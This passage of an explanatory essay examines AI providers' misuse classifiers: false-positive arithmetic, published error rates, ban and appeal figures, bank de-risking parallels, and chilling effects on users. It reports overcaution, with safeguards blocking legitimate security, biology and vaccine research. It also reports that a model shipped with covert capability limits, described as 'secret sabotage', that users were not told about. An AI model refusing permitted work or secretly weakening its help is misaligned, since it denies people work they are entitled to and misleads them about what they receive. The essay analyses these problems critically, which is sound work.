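The ratio of correct to false flags after the first check is

(malicious ÷ innocent conversations) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

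The second check multiplies this ratio by 90, because it keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Precision after one check | Precision after both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 46% |
| First check catches 100% instead of 95% | 1.0% | 47% |
| First check wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 8.7% | 90% |
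| 10,000 malicious conversations instead of 1,000 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 100 malicious conversations instead of 1,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Second check keeps 10% of false flags instead of 1% | 0.9% | 8% |

Catching every malicious conversation hardly changes precision, which depends far more on the false-positive rate and the number of malicious conversations. Of those two, the provider controls only the false-positive rate. The provider can search a narrower group in which misuse is more common, such as accounts that connect through proxy services, but then the innocent members of that group receive the false flags.

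The example also assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. If one model flags a poisoning scene in a novel because it reads like a real plan, a similar model may flag it too. A second check helps most when it has information the first lacked, such as the rest of the manuscript.

### The error rates Anthropic has published

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them from a written list of rules about what to allow, and has published unusually detailed figures for them. The first version refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, run in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, flagged 0.05 percent.

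Both figures include correct refusals, so the false-positive rates must be somewhat lower. Still, refusing 0.05 percent of 100 million requests means 50,000 refusals. Even if those included all 1,000 malicious requests from the example, 98 percent would be mistakes.

The successor also works in two stages. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system refuses about one in 110 of those requests, close to the 1 percent in the worked example. But the first stage is far less selective than the classifier in the example, so the system ends up flagging a much larger share of traffic.

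The new design reduced refusals by less than the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 percent suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. The new design's main gains were in cost and resistance to attacks.

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26 percent of those from GPQA, which has much harder, graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. But if chemists sent 0.2 percent of a provider's requests, and its classifier wrongly blocked a quarter of theirs and nobody else's, it would wrongly block only 0.05 percent of all requests.

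### When a classifier blocks legitimate work

A false positive can spoil a single answer or count against the user's account. Users usually notice a spoiled answer at once and can rephrase the question or try another model, but they may not find out about a wrong flag on their account until the provider suspends it.

Most public complaints in 2026 have been about answers users didn't get. In April, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users of Claude Code filed more than 30 reports that it had blocked seemingly harmless work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Some were doing structural biology or preparing lessons on security. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a request to find interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, small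 programs that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to code. Claude Code refused and offered a link to apply for an exemption.

The complaints intensified in June with Claude Fable 5, which passes flagged requests to a weaker model. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch. Both comments appear in *Cybersecurity researchers are unhappy with the restrictions in Anthropic's Fable* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

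False alarms fell more heavily on biologists, by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was delaying the release for everyone by weeks or months. In an outside test on seconds0.pages.dev that June, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

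In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. For Fable 5.1, released in September, it reported about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Neither announcement gives the rate before or after, so a reader can't tell whether every ordinary session now triggers an intervention or only one in a thousand does. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of the cybersecurity drop came from a decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously restricted, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone.

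Anthropic also counts false positives differently from the people it blocks. It treats virology, toxicology and molecular design as "dual-use", meaning the same work can cure or kill, and it intends its classifier to catch them. If a vaccine researcher's question triggers the classifier, Anthropic therefore counts the block as correct, even though the work is legitimate. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* presents this problem through a researcher who was trying to design a Lassa fever vaccine after the Nigerian government appealed for one. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would block this researcher if the rule covered the whole subject.

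OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program offers relief only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

None of this evidence shows how often false alarms occur. Thirty complaints are very few for a product with as many users as Claude Code, but many people who lose an answer rephrase the question instead of complaining.

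### When the flag follows the account

Repeated blocks can lead to restrictions on the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access to its most capable cybersecurity models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business customer doesn't label each of its users with a separate identifier, the whole organization may lose access. An appeal can restore access before the end of a seven-day period.

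Counting flags works badly for people whose ordinary work triggers them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of most people's requests but 1 percent of a security researcher's. Someone who sends 20 requests a day gets a false flag about once in 100 days, while a researcher who sends 200 gets two a day. If users lose access after ten flags in a week, the researcher loses it within five days.

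According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a developer's blog post, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reported that words such as "token" or "scan" set off the classifier, and that one flag then affected unrelated sessions. Some said they couldn't complete the identity check that was supposed to restore their access. These reports come from users, who can see only the system's effects. But OpenAI's design did allow a flag to affect other sessions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described account-level checks and a plan to check individual requests instead in most cases.

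Anthropic publishes its total number of bans. The figures in the table come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the January 2026 and August 2025 editions of the same page, and its *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout, whose *Public Data. Public Sources* attributes them to Anthropic.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
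|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months, and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This may mean that its systems made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or that it banned a different mix of accounts. Anthropic bans accounts for being in an unsupported country as well as for misuse, and it doesn't break the total down by cause. Many of the banned accounts may be fake, like those that Alibaba used to copy Claude.

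The table therefore gives only loose limits on how many bans were wrong. Anthropic reversed 0.4 percent of bans in the first half of 2026, which probably understates the share that were wrong because most banned users never appealed. If all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is almost certainly too high, because someone running 3,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold or reverse a ban.

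OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives headline figures for government requests and child safety reports but not for bans or appeals. European law requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. In its report for 2024, OpenAI met this requirement for account bans by describing how it trains and checks the staff who review violations, but it gave no error rate. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the 2025 figures put warnings in the same category as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content, so the category total overstates the number of suspended accounts.

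Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its consumer service, and its overview contains no error rates. Neither company's main transparency pages give the precision of its misuse flags, the number of conversations its staff read, or how many of those turned out to be innocent. A customer would need these figures to judge the risk of a stranger reading a privileged conversation by mistake.

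Users can also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to classifiers. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI said in status updates that an unspecified issue had incorrectly suspended some accounts, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella asked why the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had deactivated accounts. Someone replied, acknowledging that some deactivations had been mistakes and telling affected users to open a support ticket.

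### What a wrong alert does to a bank customer

Banks have been making this kind of mistake for much longer. Suppose the car wash owner's deposits really come from washing cars, but his bank's software keeps flagging them. Each alert takes an investigator's time, and the bank must be able to defend each suspicious activity report (SAR) to an examiner. The bank earns little from his account and can end the expense by closing it.

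A 2018 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts over money laundering risk. Common reasons included suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the account and customers' failure to answer the bank's questions adequately. Cash-intensive small businesses, such as shops and restaurants, were among those who lost accounts. SARs rarely lead to any contact from the police, so a bank may drop a customer over a suspicion that no investigator ever checks.

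The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) concluded that profit was the main factor when banks dropped whole categories of customer. Compliance costs reduce that profit, so small accounts with complicated transactions are the easiest to give up. The Treasury found that the most affected customers were charities working in dangerous countries, foreign banks with little US business, and small and medium-sized money transfer companies, which many immigrants use to send money home.

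The effects reach people whom banks don't suspect of anything. In another 2018 study, GAO examined 18 US-funded humanitarian projects in countries including Syria and Somalia, and organizations running seven of them reported trouble with banks, such as delayed or refused transfers. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, warned in 2022 that banks were also shutting out asylum seekers, even though EU law already gave them a right to a basic account.

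The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee obtained figures in 2024 showing that major banks had closed more than 140,000 small business accounts in a year, about 2.7 percent of those they held. Some of these accounts were dormant, and some owners had probably committed crimes. None of these studies reports how many closures followed a false alert, so they are better evidence of whom monitoring harms than of how often banks are wrong.

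A US customer generally has no right to an account or to a reason for losing it. Since a bank can't reveal a SAR, its safest closure letter gives no explanation. In Britain, for contracts made since April 28, 2026, banks must normally give 90 days' notice of a closure and a specific reason, with exceptions for suspected serious crime.

AI providers have the same financial incentive as banks to close flagged accounts rather than investigate them, although a person who loses a chatbot account can replace it much more easily than a refugee can find another bank. If a $20-a-month subscriber triggers flags that take a trained reviewer an hour to resolve, closing the account is cheaper than finding out whether the subscriber did anything wrong. The most exposed would be people whose use a classifier flags as unusual and who bring in little money, such as an independent security researcher with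 a personal subscription. A large bank that triggered the same flags would be less exposed because it has an account manager to call.

### The fathers Google reported

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal*, by Kashmir Hill in The New York Times in August 2022, describes the best-known case of a technology company acting on a false flag. In February 2021, a San Francisco father whom Hill calls Mark noticed that his son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers.

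Two days later, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs, as well as his phone number, which was on Google's mobile service. He explained the medical reason in an appeal, which Google rejected.

Google had also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained his searches, messages and files under a warrant. The investigator couldn't reach Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked, but concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police findings, and it still refused to restore his account. A father in Houston, who had photographed his son's infection at a doctor's request, also lost his account and didn't get it back after the police cleared him.

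These mistakes came from a classifier Google used to look for new abuse images. Finding new images is valuable because they may show a child who is still in danger. Hash matching, which finds only known images, would not have caused these mistakes. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over abuse material in 2021, so two known mistakes can't show how often it was wrong.

Google's staff review what the classifier flags before reporting it. But the reviewer saw the photograph without the nurse's request, and the photograph alone may not show whether it was taken for medical care or abuse. The police correctly cleared Mark because they could read his messages, but that took a far deeper search of his private life than the one that had flagged him.

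AI companies now run similar classifiers on the images people upload to chatbots. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 2,018 child safety reports based on a classifier for new material, compared with 12,614 based on hash matching. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's rash may send the same kind of photograph Mark did. The chatbot usually receives the parent's question too, so a reviewer who sees both has a better chance of understanding the picture.

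### Requiring more certainty before harsher action

A provider can set the certainty it needs by comparing two harms. Let *A* be the harm of acting against an innocent user and *M* the harm of failing to act against a malicious one. If *p* is the probability that a flag is correct, acting does less harm on average when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If missing a malicious request is 200 times as harmful as needlessly sending someone to a weaker model, switching models is justified when at least about 0.5 percent of flags are correct. The first check in the worked example is enough on its own, with a precision of 0.9 percent. If a wrongful ban does as much harm as leaving a malicious user in place, at least 50 percent of flags must be correct to justify a ban, and precision after both checks is only 46 percent.

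Since *M* is enormous for biological weapons, this reasoning supports blocking suspicious answers on weak evidence, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but not banning people on the same evidence. Once the classifier has blocked the answer, a ban prevents only whatever the user might do next, so *M* is smaller for the ban.

Providers partly follow this principle. When a business customer labels its users, OpenAI suspends an individual only after human review and warnings. When the customer doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the entire organization. The harm to innocent people is therefore greatest when OpenAI has the least information about who is responsible.

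### Telling users and hearing appeals

Fable 5 also launched with covert limits on some of its capabilities, which AI researchers and developers called "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic dropped the secrecy within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower and produce very few false positives. It called choosing the invisible kind "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users every switch to a weaker model.

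Anthropic is right that giving notice has a drawback, because a broad, visible safeguard may block more innocent people than a narrow, hidden one. But a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard is limiting the model's answers may publish a wrong result or spend weeks looking for a fault in their own work. Only users who are notified can report the mistakes the provider needs to fix.

Users are less certain to be told about action against their accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may notify" a user with details and reasons, and warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says a banned user can log in to appeal and, in most cases, export their data. Being able to export his data would have helped Mark greatly.

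Appeals correct many mistakes. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Most moderation concerns individual posts, which are easier to reconsider than a whole account, so the figure isn't a fair benchmark for Anthropic's 11 percent. It still suggests that companies' first decisions are less reliable than their ban notices imply.

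An independent reviewer would avoid the conflict of interest that a company has when it decides appeals against its own bans, but may not get to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found that in the vast majority of account suspension cases the platform could not or would not supply the content behind the decision. Quick deletion could create the same problem for AI users. If a provider keeps a malware score for years but deletes the conversation, a novelist who was wrongly flagged has no way to prove that the text was a chapter of a novel. Keeping flagged text therefore protects some innocent users, provided that they or an independent reviewer can use it. If the customer's own staff reviewed flags, the customer would already have the text.

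### Exemptions for verified users

Providers can also loosen their classifiers for people who prove that they do legitimate work. When these people make requests that look dangerous, they are more likely to be innocent than other users, so the provider can flag fewer of them. OpenAI lets security professionals verify their identity through *Trusted access for cyber*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which cover work ranging from malware analysis to authorized attacks on systems such as power grids.

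An individual can join only Anthropic's lowest tier, and must provide a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. An organization that wants to run penetration tests (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) needs background checks, tightly controlled devices and evidence of past work. A small testing firm without certain industry credentials must have been in business for at least a year. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the middle tier.

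These rules are sensible precautions against new front companies, but they also favor established firms, much as bank monitoring favors customers with complete paperwork. A self-taught researcher in Lagos may do the same work as a team at IBM and have none of the documents. Anthropic tells even approved members to expect some wrongful blocks, and it can withdraw their access at its sole discretion.

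Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program, except organizations that already have an exemption for its most powerful models. A security consultant with confidential clients may therefore have to choose between using a model that refuses the work and letting the provider keep a record of it.

### Publishing error rates

Most arguments about false positives would be easier to settle if providers published how often their flags are wrong, which they could do without revealing what triggers a flag. A provider could have independent reviewers judge a random sample of flags, then report the share that were correct separately for blocks, bans and reports to the police. About 1,000 flags would be enough to estimate each figure to within roughly three percentage points.

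The results would be most useful if they also covered particular groups, such as chemists or people writing in Russian, because a few groups can have a high false-alarm rate even when the average is low. Publishing them regularly might also counter the incentive to over-report in Takáts's crying-wolf model, since a company that flagged everything to protect itself would have to disclose that almost all its flags were false alarms.

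However, measuring errors also intrudes on privacy, because someone has to read the sampled conversations. If the base-rate calculation is roughly right, most of them will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

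## Whether monitoring changes what people ask

Monitoring may harm people whom no classifier flags, if they hold back lawful questions because they think someone is watching. For example, a nurse who drinks too much might want to know whether she could lose her license for seeking treatment. If she doesn't ask ChatGPT because a stranger might read the question, no log or transparency report will show that she held back.

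This is called a chilling effect. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes it as the inhibition of otherwise legal behavior because of government observation, and observation by a company could work the same way. A fall in use doesn't prove a chilling effect. The lost activity has to be lawful, since misuse monitoring is partly meant to scare off hackers. Awareness of monitoring also has to be the cause, which means ruling out other changes at the time. The harm depends on where people take their questions instead. If the nurse asks a lawyer, she has lost some money and convenience, but if she asks nobody, she may stay untreated.

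### Searching and reading after Snowden

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Millions of people learned about the surveillance within days, so researchers could compare behavior before and after the disclosure.

The best-known study, Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban". Views fell by nearly 30 percent after the revelations. They fell further for subjects that survey respondents had rated especially sensitive, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the Toronto research center where Penney was a fellow. Reading these articles is lawful, and very few of the people who stopped reading them were probably terrorists.

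Penney's evidence is weakest on what caused the decline. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles like these, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. The larger fall for sensitive subjects supports Penney's explanation, although the most sensitive subjects may also have been the ones most in the news that spring. Page counts also can't show whether a reader gave up on the subject or read about it somewhere else.

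In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how sensitive each term was, including whether it might cause trouble with the government or embarrassment in front of a friend. After June 2013, people searched less for terms they thought might get them in trouble with the US government, according to the abstract published by The Living Library. One version of the paper reported a drop of roughly 10 percent for the riskiest terms.

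Some news reports said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, called that a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. The data came from Google Trends, which reports a term's relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so the researchers couldn't count how many searches had disappeared. The effect may also have been brief. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported that Penney put the decline in earlier Google research at about 5 percent and noted that searches recovered within a few months.

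The ratings help separate fear of the state from embarrassment. Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", although users in other countries did, according to Priceonomics. The nurse's question is closer to those than to "car bomb". But the 2013 news was about a spy agency, so the American result is weak evidence of how people would react to learning that a company's staff could read their searches.

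### An experiment on speaking out

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communications researcher at Wayne State University, ran an experiment with 255 participants. She reminded some of them that the government monitors what people do online, then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to respond.

The reminder's effect depended on whether participants thought they were in the minority and whether they accepted surveillance as necessary, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016). Supporters of surveillance became less willing to speak when they held the minority opinion and more willing when they agreed with the majority. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly, and together the two groups made up most of the sample, according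 to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than either time series, but 255 people is a small sample to divide by both opinion and attitude to surveillance, and participants reported what they would do about an invented post. Chatbot users also have no audience to offend, so someone who avoids an unpopular remark on Facebook because friends will see it may still ask Claude about the subject in private.

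### What people already tell chatbots

The evidence on chatbots mostly shows that people share a lot with them. KFF (2026), a health research organization, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 77 percent were worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet among the third of adults who had used AI for health advice in the past year, 41 percent had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes.

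Worry may still have stopped some of the others. Of the people who had uploaded medical information, 65 percent were concerned about its privacy, compared with 77 percent of the public. This gap would appear if the most worried people held back, but also if people who like technology both worry less and upload more.

Chatbots are attractive for some subjects because they seem private. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June, in which 18 percent said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Among people who used chatbots for health, 29 percent were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26 percent were not too or not at all comfortable. People may therefore still ask a chatbot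 that logs everything more than they would have asked a doctor. Measuring the chilling effect requires comparing that chatbot with an equally good one that nobody monitors.

Product design also encourages disclosure. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some told it about grief and trauma. A few typed instead of speaking because they thought they would get carried away in a voice conversation.

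Surveys of chatbot users miss people who stay away because of privacy worries. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent of US adults told Pew in February that they never used chatbots. Of these, 54 percent called concern about how their personal information would be used a major reason. That is more than a quarter of all adults, but privacy worries may not be what kept all of them away. Respondents could give several reasons, and 60 percent called lack of interest a major one. Someone who has no use for a chatbot gives up nothing by objecting to its privacy policy. Concern about how personal information will be used also covers advertising, training and data theft as well as misuse monitoring.

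### How many users know that their chats are stored

Monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, found that 53 percent didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25 percent knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats. About 43 percent knew none of the survey's six facts about how companies store, review and disclose conversations. DuckDuckGo sells a private AI chat service and benefits from alarming results, but low awareness is plausible. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the leading developers' privacy policies, criticizes their ambiguous language, such as saying that a developer "may" use data in ways it actually does.

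Two small experiments suggest that people share more when nothing reminds them of privacy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people did tasks with a chatbot using material that contained sensitive details, and eight showed no sign of trying to protect them. The researchers then added a panel that flagged sensitive information before it was sent. Of the nine people who tried to send some, three anonymized everything flagged, five anonymized part of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The details came with the tasks, so participants may have been more careless with them than with their own secrets.

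In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic. Some could edit the transcript afterwards, and those who had an AI tool to help left less identifying information in it. This suggests people had told the chatbot more than they wanted to keep on record.

If most users don't know that a reviewer might read their chats, their heavy use and openness today can't show that they accept monitoring. A widely reported leak or prosecution could change their behavior quickly, as Snowden's documents may have done in 2013.

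### Training, human readers and police

People may fear that a model will learn from their chats, that an employee will read them or that the police will get them. These fears call for different remedies. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58 percent were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, but people who are uncomfortable may still ask the same questions.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of the fears. In this survey experiment, 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied who received the conversations, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100, and the average was about 38.

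| Detail in the scenario | Compared with | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| User not told about the collection | User asked for consent in advance | −4.2 |
| Identifying details left in | Identifying details removed | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymized | Conversations anonymized | −1.4 |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism | Improving users' experience | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Purpose is training AI models | Improving users' experience | −0.4 (not significant) |
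| Recipient is a government agency | A hospital | −0.2 (not significant) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about safeguards than about who gets the data or why. The table supports a weaker version of this. Fighting terrorism lowered the rating as much as the lack of anonymity did, but that estimate is less precise because the study spread its scenarios across eight purposes. The margin of error for the government agency is about two points either way, so the study rules out a large difference between an agency and a hospital. But all the effects are small, possibly because people who read 30 similar scenarios stop paying attention to the details.

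The study also measured approval, which may not predict behavior. On average, participants doubted that their chats would stay private, and 82 percent considered them sensitive. Even so, 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal questions. The legal figure may be low because people hold back or because few need legal help in a given year, and we can't tell which from the survey.

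None of the scenarios involved an employee of the AI company reading a flagged conversation. The best evidence on human readers is an anecdote from *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual health chatbot. One participant asked who might review her conversations and said the reviewer's gender affected what she felt comfortable asking. She said she could ask a female researcher anything. Others seemed more concerned with people nearby. One was reluctant to say her problems aloud to a chatbot, and three left their messages undeleted because they shared the phone only with a female relative. It mattered a good deal to these women who the reader was, as it did to Anthropic's business customers.

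There is even less evidence about police. The Google study suggests that some people avoid words they think will interest the government, but Tran's participants barely distinguished between a government agency and a hospital. Few people in DuckDuckGo's survey knew about subpoenas, though more may learn about them as court cases involving chat logs get more attention.

### Whether a promise of privacy helps

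If people hold back because they fear someone will read what they write, a credible promise of privacy should make them more open. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress and sleep. Half read that the chatbot would collect as little personal information as possible, protect what it collected and not use identifiable information for unrelated purposes.

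The promise had a large effect on how well protected students felt (0.91 standard deviations), but this shows little more than that they had read it. Students who felt better protected were also more willing to use the chatbot as a supplementary source of support. The researchers didn't randomly assign that feeling, though, so more trusting students may have been likelier both to feel protected and to be willing to use the chatbot. Nobody in the experiment told a chatbot anything, so it doesn't show whether the promise would have led students to disclose more.

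A promise of confidentiality can also remind people of a risk they had not considered. The nurse might type her question without hesitation on a screen with no notice, but stop if she reads that only authorized staff can see flagged conversations.

### People who avoid banks

Banks have monitored customers long enough for people to have adapted. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, regularly surveys households and asks those without a bank account why they don't have one. In 2019, about 5 percent of households had no account. About 36 percent of these gave privacy as one reason, but only about 7 percent called it their main reason. The main reason for 29 percent was that they couldn't meet minimum balance requirements.

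Privacy was the main reason roughly one US household in 250 had no bank account, and part of the reason for about one in 50. Those figures probably overstate the effect of government reporting, because a household may want privacy from a debt collector or a former spouse rather than the government. After half a century of the Bank Secrecy Act, very few Americans stay out of banks because of surveillance. Living without an account is expensive and awkward, though, so many people may dislike the monitoring and accept it anyway.

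Some people keep their bank account but split their deposits to avoid triggering a report, a crime called structuring. In 2017, the inspector general who oversees the IRS reviewed a sample of cases in which the agency had seized money for structuring. In about nine out of ten, the money appeared to come from lawful sources. Because structuring is illegal, this isn't a pure chilling effect, but these depositors changed their behavior to avoid a report on money they had every right to deposit. Some may only have wanted to avoid paperwork. The sample also covers only people the IRS pursued, so it can't show how common structuring is.

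Chatbot users can do something similar by asking a vaguer question. The nurse might write that a friend in "a regulated job" has a health problem. The provider's count of conversations stays the same, but she gets a worse answer because she left out her profession, her state and the drinking.

### How growth can hide a loss

More than a billion people now use AI, even though providers disclose in their policies that they log conversations. In the US, the share of adults who have used chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in Pew's latest survey (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). If monitoring scared many people away, we would expect slower growth.

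This is good evidence against a large effect on total use, but weak evidence about particular questions. Suppose 2 percent of conversations concern the user's own legal trouble, and fear of being read prevents a third of the conversations people would otherwise have had on that subject. Monitoring would then reduce total use by less than 1 percent. Nobody would notice that in a market growing this fast, even though the loss would be severe for people facing eviction or deportation.

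The harm would probably also be uneven. An immigrant, a dissident or a doctor with an addiction may have much more to lose if a chat gets out than someone asking for a pasta recipe. The people with most to gain from confidential advice may therefore be the first to stop asking for it. The evidence so far neither confirms nor rules this out, because the surveys report averages and the experiments use small groups or invented situations.

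### An experiment that would decide it

An AI provider could measure the effect by randomly assigning users to see different true statements about its policy. One group would see no notice. Others would read that software checks chats for misuse, that trained staff may read flagged chats, or that the provider must hand over chats when a court orders it. Among users who allow training, another group could read that the provider trains on their conversations. The provider would compare how often each group asked lawful medical, legal and political questions. It would do this over several months, because the fall in Google searches seems to have faded in about that time.

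*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) tests a similar idea by comparing a chatbot that introduces itself as a "friendly stranger" and shows no earlier sessions with a companion that gets to know the user. But the two chatbots also differ in personality, so a difference in disclosure could come from either the relationship or the apparent permanence of the record. Testing different notices inside the same product would avoid that problem.

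The sample would have to be large. If a share *p* of users normally raises a subject and the provider wants to detect a fall of *d*, each group needs about

16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

people, by a standard rule that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a subject that 2 percent of users raise in a month, detecting a fall of one-tenth means *d* is 0.002, and each group needs about 78,000 people. That is beyond most university researchers but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

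The provider would need to count questions, measure how much relevant detail users included, and ask a sample of them whether they had used another source, because people may ask vaguer questions or take them elsewhere. A model could label each question's topic and report only totals. This is itself a form of monitoring, and participants would have to agree to it in general terms without learning which notice was being tested.

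Showing users notices tests only the effect of knowing about a policy. To test whether the policy itself matters, the provider could delete some users' chats immediately and tell them so. If these users asked many more legal and medical questions than users who had read an equally prominent notice about 30-day storage, retention itself would be discouraging such questions. If only the notice about human readers reduced them, the provider could keep the records and recover most of the lost questions by restricting who reads flagged chats.

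## How conversations reach police, courts and intruders

The nurse who hesitates to ask a chatbot about her drinking probably imagines an employee of the AI company reading her question. The company may also pass the conversation to the police, a judge may order the company to hand it over, or a thief may copy it. A provider that stores chats to catch hackers can promise not to use them for anything else, but it can't promise that a court or a thief won't.

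### Reports the provider makes itself

US law lets a provider show police a user's messages without a warrant if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, though the provider has no clear duty to do so, as de Mello Barreto notes.

Child sexual abuse material is the exception, because providers must report what they find. Since 2024, the reporting law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) has required providers to preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days. A provider that mistakenly reports a family photograph may therefore have to keep it long after it would normally have been deleted.

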